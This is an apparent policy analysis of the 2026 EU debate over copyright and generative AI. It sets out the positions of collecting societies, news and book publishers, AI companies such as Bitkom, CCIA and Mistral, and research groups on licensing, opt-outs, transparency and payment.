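| Universidad Carlos III de Madrid and Know Media | SGAE | Music, Spain | Up to 28% by 2028 |
| HBS Economics | Koda | Music, Denmark | 28% by 2030 |
| PMP Strategy | CISAC | Music and audiovisual, worldwide | 24% and 21% by 2028 |

GESAC gives the percentages without the methods. It does not say whether a 27 per cent loss is measured against what composers earn today or what they would have earned without AI. In a growing market, the second kind of loss can occur while incomes rise. The forecasts are very close to one another, but that is weak confirmation if they rest on similar assumptions, and the organisations behind them have an interest in a high figure. The societies' collections for 2026 and 2027 will be a better test.

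GESAC also cites figures from the streaming service Deezer, which reported in April 2026 that AI-generated tracks made up 44 per cent of new uploads. This is an observation rather than a forecast, but it doesn't show how much people listen to these tracks. Deezer also found that up to 85 per cent of the streams of fully AI-generated tracks in 2025 were fraudulent. Unless a service filters these streams out, they can take money from musicians, because streaming services divide a pool of revenue according to streams.

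Initiative Urheberrecht gives no figures for translators, but it says clients increasingly send them machine translations to correct, typically at much lower rates.

### Payment for creators who no longer hold the rights

A screenwriter usually signs over her rights to the producer, often for a single fee. Lawyers call this a buy-out. If an AI company later wants to train on the film, it needs the producer's permission, and the producer receives the licence fee. The screenwriter gets only what her contract provides, which may be nothing. Initiative Urheberrecht gives performing actors and employed journalists as further examples, and argues that no improvement in licensing can help people who cannot grant a licence.

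It therefore proposes a statutory remuneration right that belongs to the individual author or performer, who could not waive it. The AI company would pay this on top of any licence fee, through a collecting society. Without the ban on waivers, a producer could make the screenwriter give up the new right in the same contract as the old ones. SAA wants a similar right, with a payment for each training activity and for the later use of the works to generate output.

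Initiative Urheberrecht concedes that nobody can trace each generated song to the songs it draws on. It would therefore charge for output by a rough measure, such as the number of songs a service generates in a billing period or its revenue from them. Services whose output replaces human work would pay a higher rate than those that only analyse works. Collecting societies and AI companies would negotiate the rates, and the societies would divide the money by an agreed formula, as they already do for other uses they cannot trace. The formula would be crude, so some of the money would go to composers whose music the service never used.

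Initiative Urheberrecht rejects a one-off payment at the time of training, because a model may earn money for years afterwards and the author would bear the whole risk of having sold too cheaply.

GESAC also wants money from output, but by a different legal route. It asks the EU to confirm that authors' existing exclusive rights extend to AI-generated output, or else to create a new right for it. Broadcasters, streaming platforms and venues that play AI-generated music would then need a licence, as would the AI company. This is the more ambitious claim, because copyright has traditionally required a copy to contain something recognisable from the original work.

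Software can also imitate a singer's voice on recordings she never made. Payment does not solve this problem for performers, and Initiative Urheberrecht wants a separate EU rule against such imitation. None of the states' reported requests covers it.

### Collective licensing

An AI company cannot negotiate with a million songwriters individually, and most songwriters could not afford a lawyer for such talks. With a collective licence, a society such as GEMA grants permission for its whole catalogue at one price and passes the money on. GESAC's *Gen AI & Copyright* calls this the most effective way to combine wide access, legal certainty and appropriate pay. The authors' societies that GESAC represents have an obvious interest in saying so, but it is hard to think of a cheaper way to handle large numbers of small payments.

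An ordinary collective licence covers only the works of the society's members. Under Article 12 of the 2019 Copyright Directive, member states may allow extended collective licensing, in which a sufficiently representative society also licenses the works of non-members unless they object. This would give AI companies nearly complete coverage, but Initiative Urheberrecht accepts it only as a supplement in a few sectors. It argues that no society represents enough creators in the other sectors, and objects that the law would treat an illustrator who had never heard of the scheme as having agreed to it.

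### The right to refuse, or the right to be paid

The European Writers' Council wants licensing to be entirely voluntary and rejects any new exception or compulsory licence for AI. IMPALA, the association of independent record labels, took much the same position in its comments on the Parliament's resolution (2026), insisting on exclusive rights and the contractual freedom to decide whether to authorise a use. Voluntary licensing helps owners of rights that AI companies particularly want more than it helps other rights holders. GESAC complains that the few existing licences are concentrated among major rights holders and that European authors and composers get nothing from them.

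Even in music, an exclusive right does not always let musicians refuse the use of their work in AI, and their dispute is at least partly with their own business partners. Universal and Warner have made agreements with AI music companies, and in June 2026, 29 organisations representing songwriters signed a letter calling for artists to have a say in such deals, according to Cunningham (2026), in *AIM Ireland and other Industry bodies call for consent*. A coalition quoted by Houghton (2026), in *Global Artists Groups Demand Musicians Consent In AI Deals*, said the future of music should be built with artists, "not imposed on them".

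A screenwriter or actor who has sold her rights can no longer refuse the use of her work, so a statutory payment only benefits her. An illustrator who still holds his rights and does not want AI trained on his drawings may see the payment as a price that lets others take them. Initiative Urheberrecht has both kinds of creator among its members and tries to satisfy both. Its proposed payment would be due when a work is used but would not make the use lawful, and the illustrator could still opt out or sue.

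AI companies would have little reason to like this, since they would pay and could still be sued. A legislature that introduces a payment will probably face pressure to give them legal certainty in return. The German government's later proposal links payment to legal certainty, because only rights holders who leave their works available for training would share in the money.

Unlike a negotiated licence, a statutory payment also depends on politics. Many EU countries already compensate creators for private copying, usually through a charge on devices. According to AEPO-ARTIS, the Finnish government has proposed to halve this compensation, and a Czech proposal would have cut it by 90 per cent. Creators who had given up the right to refuse use of their works could not withdraw them in response to such a cut.

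Collecting societies stand to gain under either model, but in different ways. Composers commonly entrust their rights to a society, which is why GEMA can refuse a licence and take OpenAI to court. Exclusive rights therefore strengthen the music societies, and GESAC wants to extend those rights. Societies for screenwriters and actors often have no such rights to license, because the producers hold them. A statutory right would give these societies money to collect, and they would deduct their costs before passing on the rest.

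## How did news and book publishers respond?

Publishers' associations said much less about the November request than the music societies did. The only direct reaction that may have included them was an appeal by representatives of French rights holders. On 19 November, the day before the ministers met, these representatives urged President Emmanuel Macron and his government to support the initiative (Burnod, 2026, *IA et droit d'auteur*).

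There is no known direct reaction from the European Publishers Council, News Media Europe, or the European newspaper and magazine associations ENPA and EMMA, or from their German counterparts, BDZV and MVFP. It is unclear whether comments came from the Federation of European Publishers (FEP), which represents book publishers; the international association of academic publishers (STM); the German book trade association (Börsenverein); or publishers' bodies in Spain and Poland.

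This silence probably does not mean disagreement, since several of these bodies had been asking for new rules all year. In March, EMMA, ENPA and News Media Europe jointly welcomed the Parliament's resolution and urged the Commission to act quickly (EMMA, *European Press Publishers welcome adoption of EP report on Copyright and GenAI*, 2026). In October, German and Canadian newspaper and magazine publishers formed an alliance to protect journalism from AI, according to dpa-AFX's *Verlegerverbände schließen Bündnis gegen KI-Risiken* (2026). Three days after the ministers met, French publishing, press, music and film organisations launched a citizens' consultation (Satellifacts, *Création et IA*, 2026), but the consultation does not seem to be a response to the request.

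News Media Europe has the most detailed standing position, which it sent to the Commission in June 2026. The association represents more than 2,700 news brands through national associations from thirteen countries.

### How an AI answer replaces a visit

Novelists mainly worry that developers trained models on their books. News publishers share that worry, but they also lose readers to answers that AI services generate from current articles.

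For example, a regional newspaper might report that the town council will close the swimming pool. A model trained before the report contains nothing about the closure, so the AI service has to fetch the article. Its crawler copies the page, and the service splits the text into passages and stores them in a searchable index. When a resident asks why the pool is closing, the system finds the most relevant passages and adds them to the question, and the model writes a short answer, often with a link to the newspaper. The resident then has little reason to click. Without that visit, the newspaper earns no advertising revenue and gets no chance to sell a subscription, although it paid a reporter to cover the council meeting.

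Many people are content with a summary of the news, though few would accept one in place of a novel or a song. News also loses most of its value within days, so a court victory three years later is worth less to a newspaper than to a composer. Copyright does not protect facts, so a chatbot that reports in its own words that a local pool has closed may not have copied anything that belongs to the newspaper's reporter.

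News publishers have one advantage over the novelist, whose book may already be in the training set. AI services need new articles every day, so publishers can try to withhold future ones. But withholding them is difficult. The Dutch publishers' association NDP Nieuwsmedia found that crawlers did not respect robots.txt opt-outs at all, according to News Media Europe, which does not say how many crawlers or websites the study covered. Other websites also copy articles from behind paywalls and republish them without an opt-out, so an AI company can take the text without visiting the publisher's site.

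The form of the opt-out is also disputed. Many publishers have reserved their rights in ordinary language in their terms and conditions, and News Media Europe maintains that the 2019 Copyright Directive requires AI companies to recognise such reservations. The Hamburg appeal court rejected a reservation of this kind in the Kneschke case. AI providers told a Commission workshop in June 2026 that even the available technical protocols were not developed enough.

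Publishers have a harder time negotiating with Google because it runs both an AI service and the search engine that sends many readers to news sites. They depend on the company for visibility and advertising revenue, so they cannot easily break off talks. In December 2025, the Commission opened a competition investigation into Google's use of publishers' content for AI.

### How many visits do publishers lose?

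News Media Europe cites figures from Spain and Denmark, which are the best available. In Spain, the market research company GfK found that 52 per cent of the population had used at least one AI tool, excluding AI features in search engines, in the month before its December 2025 count. About one AI session in 434 led to a visit to a publisher's website. This ratio alone doesn't show how many visits publishers have lost, because people also use chatbots to write letters, plan holidays and fix code, and most of those sessions would never have led to a newspaper.

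GfK's figures on search are more informative. The share of searches that did not lead to any external site rose from about 62 per cent in January 2024 to about 72 per cent in October 2025. Searches that did lead to another site therefore fell from about 38 in a hundred to about 28, a drop of about a quarter. Google introduced AI Overviews, its summaries above the search results, in Spain in May 2025, and later added AI Mode, which answers in the style of a chatbot. We can't tell from these two figures how much of the change came before May 2025. The lost visits also include those to shops, encyclopaedias and every other kind of site.

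The Danish study is larger and focuses more on news. The media association Danske Medier and DPCMO, which licenses content for Danish publishers, analysed almost 1.8 billion internet sessions between January 2024 and January 2026. They found that Google's AI Mode sent zero per cent of its users to media websites. Time spent on Google searches that ended without a click more than doubled after AI Mode launched. Time spent on AI services rose by more than 600 per cent, but this increase is hard to interpret without the starting level.

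Google supplies about 13 per cent of all traffic to Danish media, and up to 24 per cent for several local and regional outlets. These shares are a rough estimate of the traffic publishers could still lose if all visits from Google stopped. The estimate leaves out people who used to open a newspaper's home page and now ask a chatbot instead. It also treats all visits alike, although a first-time visitor from a search engine may later subscribe.

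Neither study shows how many AI users would otherwise have opened an article. To measure this, researchers would need to compare similar searches with and without an AI answer. The Danish publishers also have an interest in the result. Even so, a service that answers questions about the news and sends almost nobody to news sites very likely reduces their traffic, though by an uncertain amount.

### Why the press publishers' right brings in so little

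Article 15 of the 2019 Copyright Directive was supposed to make online services pay for news. In June 2025, Denmark asked the other EU governments how well this had worked, partly to draw lessons for AI licensing. Nineteen answered this part of the questionnaire. Denmark's draft summary of their replies, in the Council of the European Union's *Policy questionnaire regarding lessons learned on Article 15 of the CDSM Directive* (2025), mostly concerns search engines and similar services, but a publisher would face many of the same obstacles in seeking payment from a chatbot company.

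The publisher first has to show that the right applies. Several governments found it unclear which online services and publications Article 15 covers, what counts as a reproduction, and how long a "very short extract" can be. Reproduction is even harder to determine with a chatbot. In the pending Like Company case, Google's lawyers argued that its model builds text from learned patterns and does not retrieve stored passages, Hong reported for Courthouse News.

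If the right applies, the publisher needs a price, which requires data on how often the service showed its articles and what the service earned from them. Publishers in several countries complained that certain services refuse to share this data. The problem is much worse with AI. In the case of the swimming pool story, the newspaper can see in its server logs that a crawler came, but not how many answers the service used the article in.

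When negotiations fail, often nobody can impose a result. Most governments have set up some way to help the two sides agree, but the boards and committees usually only mediate, and many can act only if one of the parties involves them. In one unnamed country, the culture ministry can set the payment itself, subject to court review. In another, the ministry rejected the rates a collecting society had proposed. Several publishers then left the society, and it gave up its authorisation to license on behalf of the whole press.

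Publishers have still reached some agreements. One service, presumably Google, had licences for more than 5,000 publications in twenty-four EU countries. Most of the known agreements are individual, and several of these use the service's standard terms. Eight governments knew of no agreements.

The payments to publishers are small. News Media Europe cites an estimate by PDLN, a network of press licensing organisations, that publishers in a country of five million people might together receive €1.25 million a year if they negotiate collectively and have agreements with both Google and Microsoft. Divided among a thousand titles, that can leave as little as €1,000 each after costs, which would pay for little legal work. News Media Europe also accuses platforms of bundling payment for the right with commercial products, which makes it impossible to tell what the right itself is worth. The French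 competition authority fined Google €500 million in July 2021 in a dispute over such payments.

Governments disagree on whether Article 15, the press publishers' right, needs to change. Five of them reported no problems with the EU rules. The services say their offers follow objective and consistent criteria. In its stocktaking paper of December 2025, the Council of the European Union recorded that about half of the responding states had expressed no wish for changes to the right. A majority did want immediate further action on AI licensing. News publishers may therefore have more success if they present their demands as part of an AI law than if they ask for a better Article 15.

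### What news publishers ask for instead

News Media Europe wants to keep Article 15 and make it enforceable. Like the creators' groups, it asks for a rebuttable presumption of use, preferably the version in a French bill. A court would presume that a company had used a work once there was some indication that made this plausible. The indication could come from how the company developed or ran its system, or from one of the system's answers. For example, a chatbot that mentioned the swimming pool an hour after the newspaper published its exclusive report would provide such an indication. Both the presumption and the duty to disclose which works a company had used would cover retrieval as well as training.

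The association also wants access to arbitration when a large platform refuses to negotiate or offers too little. In 2025, Denmark put one form, final-offer arbitration, to the member states. As the Council of the European Union's questionnaire describes it, each side names a price and the arbitrator must choose one of the two. An extreme price is likely to lose, so both sides have a reason to be moderate. A few governments were open to this, though they warned that it might be slow and leave little room for compromise.

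Such proposals follow Australia's 2021 law, under which the threat of arbitration alone produced 30 agreements in the first year, according to News Media Europe. But a platform can also respond by dropping news, as Meta did in Canada in 2023. This would be harder for an AI service if its users expect it to cover recent events.

Only publishers would be able to start the arbitration, and News Media Europe strongly opposes any scheme that would force publishers to license their content. An AI company would have to accept an arbitrator's price, while a newspaper could refuse to deal. This is one-sided, as technology companies will probably point out. News Media Europe justifies it by the difference in bargaining power, which is convincing for a local newspaper facing Google but less so for a large media group facing a small European AI developer.

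Publishers also fear that a platform would move their articles down in its search results if they refused its terms. News Media Europe therefore wants competition rules against such retaliation alongside any copyright proposal. It wants those rules to include the power to suspend services that break them, because it considers a fine alone too weak.

It is more cautious than many creators' groups about reopening the 2019 Copyright Directive, and would prefer targeted measures or a separate new law if those could achieve the same aims. It does not explain why, but the Parliament and the Council could weaken Article 15 as well as strengthen it once they begin to amend the directive.

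The European news agencies also put enforcement first in their June submission, *Protecting the European Information Ecosystem* (Giboi, Hübner and Krawarik, 2026). Opt-outs are especially awkward for agencies such as Germany's dpa, because their reports appear on hundreds of customers' websites.

Some licensing for AI already takes place. In Germany, PMG Presse-Monitor, which licenses newspaper articles for press reviews, began certifying media monitoring companies that use AI to compile these reviews, as it announced in *Urheberrecht und KI im Einklang*. Unlike with a general chatbot, the customers are known, the use is narrow and publishers can set conditions.

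### Book publishers and their authors

Book publishers cannot use Article 15, which covers only press publications. They rely on copyright and on the rights that authors grant them by contract. In October 2026, more than 150 of them called on the EU to make AI developers disclose the works they use for training, according to The Village Україна's *Понад 150 видавців вимагають від ЄС зобов'язати розробників ШІ розкривати дані* (2026). The authors' associations also want this.

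The two groups have less in common financially. Book publishers appeal to AI developers because a single contract can supply thousands of clean, edited texts. In 2024, HarperCollins agreed to let a technology company train on selected older non-fiction titles whose authors consented. The Authors Guild, an American writers' association, reported a price of $5,000 per title for three years, with half going to the author. Many authors thought half was too little, since the publisher was selling their writing and had few additional costs.

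Most older contracts do not mention AI, so authors and publishers can dispute who may sell the training rights. If the author kept them, the publisher needs her consent and has to offer a share she will accept. If the rights passed to the publisher with the general right to reproduce the book, she may get only what the contract provides for miscellaneous income.

A statutory remuneration right would move the dispute to the legislature. Initiative Urheberrecht wants this right to belong to the individual author, so publishers would get nothing from it unless the law gave them a share. In 2016, Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled that VG Wort, the collecting society for writers and publishers, could not simply pass part of the authors' copying compensation to publishers, and many publishers had to pay money back. Article 16 of the 2019 Copyright Directive now allows member states to give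 publishers a share of such compensation. A new law on AI would also have to settle whether publishers get a share, and until it does, book publishers have good reason to prefer licences.

### Academic publishers and the research exception

The directive excludes scientific journals from the press publishers' right. Journal authors usually receive no royalties and sign over the copyright, so the publisher can license their articles for AI training without asking them. Informa, which owns the academic publisher Taylor & Francis, announced in 2024 that Microsoft would pay more than $10 million for initial access to its content. Some academics complained that they had learned of the deal from the news.

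For these publishers, the research exception in Article 3 may matter as much as Article 4. A university that subscribes to a journal is already allowed to mine it for scientific research without paying extra. Creative Commons, the organisation behind the best-known free copyright licences, wants a much wider exception, without restrictions on commercial use, so that universities can work with companies. *Key Issues* (2026), its outline for the Commission's autumn consultation, also proposes letting researchers publish the datasets they mine, so that others can reproduce their results.

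An AI company might then be able to use a university partner to obtain what Informa sold to Microsoft. News Media Europe opposes any such widening for the same reason, and Initiative Urheberrecht's complaint about LAION shows that many creators would oppose it too.

Creative Commons would also require publicly funded researchers to put their results in an open repository immediately. Readers could then read those articles without a subscription, and AI developers would have less reason to buy licences for them. The organisation accepts that AI companies should contribute money, but it wants a levy to support openly available information in general and rejects an individual right to payment.

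## What do AI companies and technology industry groups object to?

The technology industry has been mostly silent about the November request. Neither Bitkom nor CCIA Europe, the Brussels arm of an American association of computer and internet companies, seems to have commented. Bitkom (2026) issued a statement on 20 November, the day the ministers met, but it was about Germany's new state treaty on the media. It is unclear whether the industry's other voices responded, such as DigitalEurope (the EU-level digital industry association), the German internet association eco, the German AI Association, start-up groups or individual developers.

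The industry may have seen no need to respond, since the request creates no duties and companies had already given the Commission their views in June. It did object when the European Parliament called for new rules in March. "The last thing the EU needs right now is more complexity," CCIA Europe's AI policy lead, Boniface de Champris, told the press, according to Brussels Signal (2026). He would probably view the fifteen states' request no more favourably.

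The technology industry set out its existing positions mainly in responses to the June call for evidence. *Squaring the Copyright and AI Circle* (2026), by Open Future, a think tank that campaigns for open access to knowledge, counts 33 responses from the technology industry and 241 from rights holders. Of the 33 industry respondents, 19 want to keep Article 4 as it is and nine want the EU to clarify it. These numbers are approximate because Open Future used a language model to sort the responses.

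Bitkom's July paper makes the industry's case most fully. The association has more than 2,200 members, including start-ups and almost all the large global technology companies. It describes its positions as possible compromises, but these offer rights holders little they don't already have.

### Keeping the mining exception

Bitkom assumes that Article 4 covers the training of generative models. It cites the Hamburg judgment in the Kneschke case and a 2023 statement by Thierry Breton, then a member of the Commission. It argues that copyright protects an author's expression, while training extracts only statistical patterns, so analysing lawfully obtained information does not in itself infringe copyright. Bitkom says it isn't asking for free access to paywalled articles.

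This argument is less convincing than it sounds. Training requires making copies, as Szpunar confirmed in November, so developers need the exception, and legislators can attach conditions to an exception they grant. But Szpunar's view that the three-step test leaves the exception intact helps the industry considerably.

CCIA Europe's *Refocusing the EU copyright framework on its core purposes* (2026) says that models trained only on public-domain material can perform 50 per cent worse at complex reasoning, and that restricting the exception could cost the European economy up to €600 billion a year. Both figures come from a study by Implement Consulting Group. CCIA Europe hosted the study's launch event, according to CCIA's *Rewriting EU AI and Copyright Rules Puts €600 Billion at Risk* (2026), and Tech Jack Solutions' *Industry Study Claims €600B at Risk in EU TDM Copyright Debate* reports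 that the industry commissioned the study.

The first figure describes a situation that few rights holders are asking for. In Open Future's count, the largest group of submissions, 105, favoured keeping the exception and strengthening the opt-out. Another 72 favoured excluding generative AI from the exception, but developers could still train on works they had licensed. The second figure amounts to about 3 per cent of the EU's annual output and depends on European businesses adopting AI more slowly. These businesses can use models trained outside Europe, so much of this loss would occur only if the new rules made good models worse, more expensive or unavailable in Europe.

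BSA, whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft and SAP, points out in *Business Software Alliance's Response to the European Commission Call for Evidence* (2026) that drug research, climate science and industrial automation also rely on text and data mining. Rights holders can answer that a law could exclude only generative AI from the copyright exception for such mining, as the Society of Audiovisual Authors proposes. That would protect a laboratory that uses software to classify research papers, but perhaps not one that trains a generative model on the same papers to suggest new molecules.

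Rights holders also have some institutional support for their view that the exception was never suitable for generative AI. A July 2025 study for the Parliament's legal affairs committee found that large-scale training far exceeds the exception's scope, according to Jones Day's *European Parliament's New Study on Generative AI and Copyright Calls for Overhaul*. The parliamentary assembly of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, wants states to clarify in national law that the exception does not apply to AI training.

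The Court of Justice or the legislature would have to settle the legal question. Training two otherwise similar models, one on everything Article 4 now permits and one on only public-domain and licensed works, would help answer the economic question. The difference in quality, together with the price of the licences, would show the economic burden of a narrower exception.

### Does the opt-out work?

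Bitkom's case for the exception depends on the opt-out, which it says gives creators meaningful control. It cites a 2024 study that found robots.txt files on almost 84 per cent of the websites measured. But many of these files exist to guide search engines, so the figure doesn't measure how many website owners have considered AI training or how many crawlers obey the files.

The French AI developer Mistral has provided some evidence against Bitkom on this point. In February 2026 the news site Mediapart accused it of training on works including *Harry Potter* and *The Little Prince*. Mistral told AFP that it respects opt-outs, but that some popular works have so many copies online that they are hard to exclude completely. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, considers the opt-out system unworkable, according to ITPro's *Mistral CEO calls for AI cultural levy*. Electron Libre's *Opt-out and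 generative AI* reports that seven members of the European Parliament asked the Commission in December 2025 to show that the system works.

The industry mostly wants to repair the opt-out by making it more predictable for developers. BSA wants the Commission to confirm that robots.txt is a valid way to opt out, and that an opt-out is unenforceable if software could not detect it when collecting the work. It also wants a safe harbour for works collected before an opt-out existed. If the novelist's publisher opted out a day after the crawler's visit, the developer could keep using its copy.

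CCIA Europe defends a similar rule by saying that developers cannot change a complex dataset halfway through the process of selecting data and training a model, which often takes a year or more. That is a good reason to let them finish a training run, but they could still remove the novel before training the next model.

Rights holders want an opt-out that travels with the file as metadata, so that it also covers copies on other websites. *Copyright & AI* (2026), a post on a CCIA blog, objects that people can alter this metadata and that websites routinely strip it out. Both points are true, but a robots.txt opt-out does not travel with the file at all. The post also complains that the Commission left AI developers underrepresented by keeping technology associations out of its workshops on opt-outs.

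Bitkom also rejects a central registry of opt-outs. A work missing from the registry might still have a valid opt-out elsewhere, so a developer could not safely assume that it was free to use. Several music organisations also oppose a registry, so the Commission would be building it against the wishes of many of the people it is meant to help.

Researchers could settle much of this argument with a field test. They could publish new texts on several hundred websites, with different kinds of opt-out, and use the server logs to see which crawlers downloaded them.

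### Payment and competitiveness

Bitkom treats copyright above all as a question of competitiveness, and fears that compulsory payment would widen Europe's gap with the United States in AI. By its figures, the United States produced 40 frontier AI models in 2024 and the EU three. American companies receive 61 per cent of global AI funding and European companies 6 per cent. In mid-2025, the United States had about 75 per cent of the world's GPU cluster capacity and Europe had 5 per cent. GPU clusters are the groups of chips used to train large models.

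These figures show that Europe is behind, but they are poor evidence about the effects of compulsory payment, because the gap exists under the rules Bitkom wants to keep. Those rules include a broad exception for text and data mining and do not require payment.

Bitkom's more specific arguments are stronger. It says that small developers cannot run complex licensing operations. If they had to pay for works that collecting societies manage, they might leave those works out, which would make their models worse, or train outside the EU. Bitkom also argues that authors would gain little, because the money would be spread over so many of them. The German government favours a payment but shares part of Bitkom's concern. Cornelißen reports that the government has warned that new rules could make the underlying AI models more expensive or less available.

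American developers may also face fewer restrictions. Encompass' *Copyright Is becoming industrial policy* reports that on 1 September the US Department of Justice asked a Manhattan court to treat training language models as fair use, which needs no permission or payment. But developers have faced legal costs in the United States too. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors over pirated books.

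The best answer to the argument about relocation comes from Mistral, one of the European developers that Bitkom wants to protect. In March, Mensch proposed a levy on the revenue of every commercial provider of AI models in Europe, including those based abroad, so a company could not avoid it by training its models outside Europe (Tech.eu, *AI model giants should pay a levy to operate in Europe*, 2026). AFP reported that Mistral suggested a rate of 1.0 to 1.5 per cent. A provider with revenue of €100 million would then pay between €1 million and €1.5 million, and a start-up with no revenue would pay nothing.

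Under Mistral's proposal, providers that pay the levy would no longer be liable for training on material accessible online. This would be useful to Mistral, which faces accusations about *Harry Potter*. Authors would lose the power to refuse such training. The money would go into a European fund for new content and the cultural sectors, so a novelist whose book had been used might get none of it. In its later response to the Commission, Mistral proposed the levy for a model's initial training and licences for fine-tuning and retrieval.

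Bitkom rejects levies as blunt and expensive to administer, and points out that a company might have to pay again for content it had already licensed. It prefers voluntary licences, including collective ones, and says this market is already growing. GESAC raises the serious objection that the existing deals mostly benefit major rights holders.

Germany's governing parties have promised authors fair pay for works "necessarily used" in developing generative AI. Bitkom argues that this phrase cannot apply to a large web crawl, because no individual work in it was necessary, only the aggregate. I think this argument is stronger against paying for each work than against paying at all, because collecting societies exist to charge for large collections when nobody can measure what each work contributed.

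BSA asks the Commission to find out whether rights holders are unable to license their works or simply dislike the prices on offer. The Commission could learn a lot about this by counting how many small publishers and authors' groups have approached AI companies and how many received an offer. It would also need to know how much developers spend on data compared with computing. A payment of 1 per cent of revenue is unlikely to drive a company out of Europe, but several separate licences with high minimum fees might.

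### Listing every work

The Parliament and most rights holders want AI providers to name the individual works they use. Bitkom considers this impractical. Many developers train on datasets that others compiled, such as Common Crawl, a huge public collection of web pages, and may not know which works those datasets contain. Bitkom adds that a full list could reveal trade secrets or create security risks, and that small companies would struggle with the cost.

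It suggests that rights holders should make better use of the current summaries. They can check whether the summary lists their website, search the datasets it names, and complain to the AI Office, which can demand more detailed documentation from the provider. They can also test the model. One such test, membership inference, measures the probability the model assigns to the words of a particular text. An unusually high probability suggests that the text was in the training data.

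These steps would help a large news publisher more than the novelist. Her publisher's website may be too small to appear in the summary, and a developer may have obtained her book from a private dataset that outsiders cannot search. Bitkom itself describes tests on the model as an emerging practice. A complaint to the AI Office may be her best chance, but the office would have to decide it was worth investigating.

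BSA points to a conflict between the AI Act, which requires providers to document their training data, and Article 4 of the Copyright Directive, which requires them to delete their copies once they no longer need them for mining. The tension is real but probably manageable, since a developer could delete its copy of a novel and keep a record of the novel's web address, the date of collection and a digital fingerprint. BSA also worries that an honest disclosure could serve as an admission that the company had ignored an opt-out, though rights holders would presumably see that as a reason to require disclosure.

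Confidential disclosure to a collecting society or the EUIPO would address much of the concern about trade secrets. Bitkom objects that an intermediary such as the EUIPO would hold sensitive source lists, filtering rules and supplier contracts, and would be an attractive target for hackers. It concedes that such a system is possible if the law deals with these risks.

According to Open Future, respondents demanded disclosure of individual works in 185 submissions and defended general summaries in only 13. It therefore sees transparency as the easiest option for the Commission. I am more cautious, because rights holders sent 172 of the 185, and the number of submissions doesn't measure the cost of compliance. The Commission could learn more from a pilot in which two or three developers compared their data with one collecting society's catalogue. It could then see how many works they identified,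 how many matches were wrong and what the exercise cost.

### The presumption of use

Bitkom objects most strongly to the proposal that courts presume a work was used in training. It argues that legal principles allow the burden of proof to be reversed in this way only in narrow, exceptional cases. It also considers the rule technically unworkable, because authors in the EU do not register their copyright, training sets hold billions of items, and nobody keeps a full index of what is online. CCIA Europe expects the presumption to lead to excessive litigation.

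Part of Bitkom's criticism concerns an irrebuttable presumption, which would leave a developer no way to prove its innocence. Voss proposed one in the Parliament's draft report of June 2025, but the Parliament replaced it with a rebuttable version. The presumption in the French Senate's bill is also rebuttable, applying "unless proven otherwise", according to the translation in CEPIC's *Presumption of use or how to deal with unfair use*.

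The point about a missing index is weak against a rebuttable presumption, because the novelist would name her book and the developer would have to search its own data for that one text, without needing a list of everything on the internet. Voss suggested a related tool in the draft report. Rights holders would put watermarks in their works, and AI providers would offer a search function to find them in their training material.

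Bitkom has a better case when a developer honestly doesn't know whether it used a work. A small company may have trained on a public dataset, deleted its copy as Article 4 requires, and kept only basic records. It might then lose a lawsuit over a novel it never used. Legislators could address this fairly by applying the law only to training that begins after it takes effect and specifying in advance which records are sufficient. Engineers could hide known texts in a dataset and ask a company to find them, to test whether developers can reliably show that a text is absent.

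Bitkom also says that investors have cited the French bill as a reason to move capital away from European AI, but it doesn't name them. A comparison of funding for AI companies in France and in similar countries, before and after the bill, would be more persuasive.

### Divisions within the industry

Large and small developers partly disagree about the opt-out. Meta wants to abolish it and has taken the hardest line of any technology company in Open Future's analysis. France Digitale (2026), which represents French start-ups, also thinks the opt-out restricts access to data too much, and worries that Europe will depend on models that reflect other societies' languages and values. But according to Open Future, the group asked the Commission to explore compulsory compensation in exchange for removing the opt-out. CCIA Europe, by contrast, rejects mandatory licensing outright.

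Companies that build models also have different interests from those that use them. Connect Europe, the telecoms association, supports a targeted revision of the 2019 Copyright Directive to protect rights holders, provided it applies only to model providers. A telephone company that runs a customer service chatbot on another firm's model has no training records to rebut a presumption. Connect Europe would accept new duties for model providers so that its members stay out of court. BSA also mentions the costs for software companies that integrate other firms' models, but as an argument against any change to Article 4.

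The submissions show little sign that companies that already pay for content want their competitors to pay too. OpenAI, a BSA member, has licences with several news publishers, yet BSA opposes compulsory payment. A voluntary licence gets a company something extra, such as an archive or a steady supply of current articles, at a negotiated price. A general duty to pay would add a cost without necessarily improving the company's data.

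In *Comments to European Commission Regarding the Copyright Environment in Europe* (2026), the American technology think tank ITIF opposes broad mandatory licensing for training data but supports targeted measures to address gaps in transparency and proven harm from AI output.

### Researchers, libraries and digital rights groups

Libraries, researchers and groups that campaign for open knowledge also want to keep the mining exceptions, but mainly to preserve access to knowledge. They sent the Commission 65 responses, about twice as many as the technology industry did. They care most about Article 3, the exception for scientific research.

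Articles 3 and 4 share one definition of text and data mining. If the EU declared that training a generative model falls outside this definition, universities would also lose their exception for such training. A historian who wanted to train a small model on digitised newspapers from the 1950s would then need permission from every rights holder, many of whom would be hard to find. Legislators could avoid this by excluding generative AI from Article 4 alone. Rights holders who fear that companies will use research organisations to collect data for them would probably oppose this.

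COMMUNIA is an association that campaigns for the public domain. Its *Our response to the Commission’s call for evidence* (2026) draws on two years of evidence from researchers, cultural heritage institutions, open-source AI developers and legal experts. Creative Commons says uncertainty about the scope of both exceptions already hampers public-interest research, including the development of AI for public purposes. Unlike Bitkom, it wants an EU registry of opt-outs, along with a common standard.

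Open Future counted 73 submissions in favour of a stronger research exception and a right for researchers to republish their work, 51 of them from libraries and research groups. Rights holders sent 57 of the 58 submissions against. The technology industry largely took no position on these proposals.

Several public-interest groups also want AI companies to pay. COMMUNIA supports the kind of levy that Creative Commons proposes, and both would keep the opt-out. Open Future would replace the opt-out with a statutory remuneration right that creators could not waive, financed by a levy on the commercial use of models. A university that trained a model for its own research would not owe the levy. Only seven submissions supported a statutory levy on AI providers.

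Digital rights and consumer organisations were prominent in the fight over the 2019 Copyright Directive, but most have been absent this time. EDRi, the European network of digital rights groups, and BEUC, the main European consumer organisation, did not respond to the June call. Euroconsumers, the only consumer organisation that responded, wants creators to be paid when AI companies earn money from a model instead of when they train it.

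## What did Germany propose a week later?

On 27 November 2026 the press agency dpa reported on the German government's reply to the Commission's copyright consultation. The government wants AI providers to pay for generating content in the EU rather than for training on protected works. They would owe the payment when their models produce content that competes with human works, according to tagesschau's *Bundesregierung will KI-Anbieter zur Kasse bitten* (2026).

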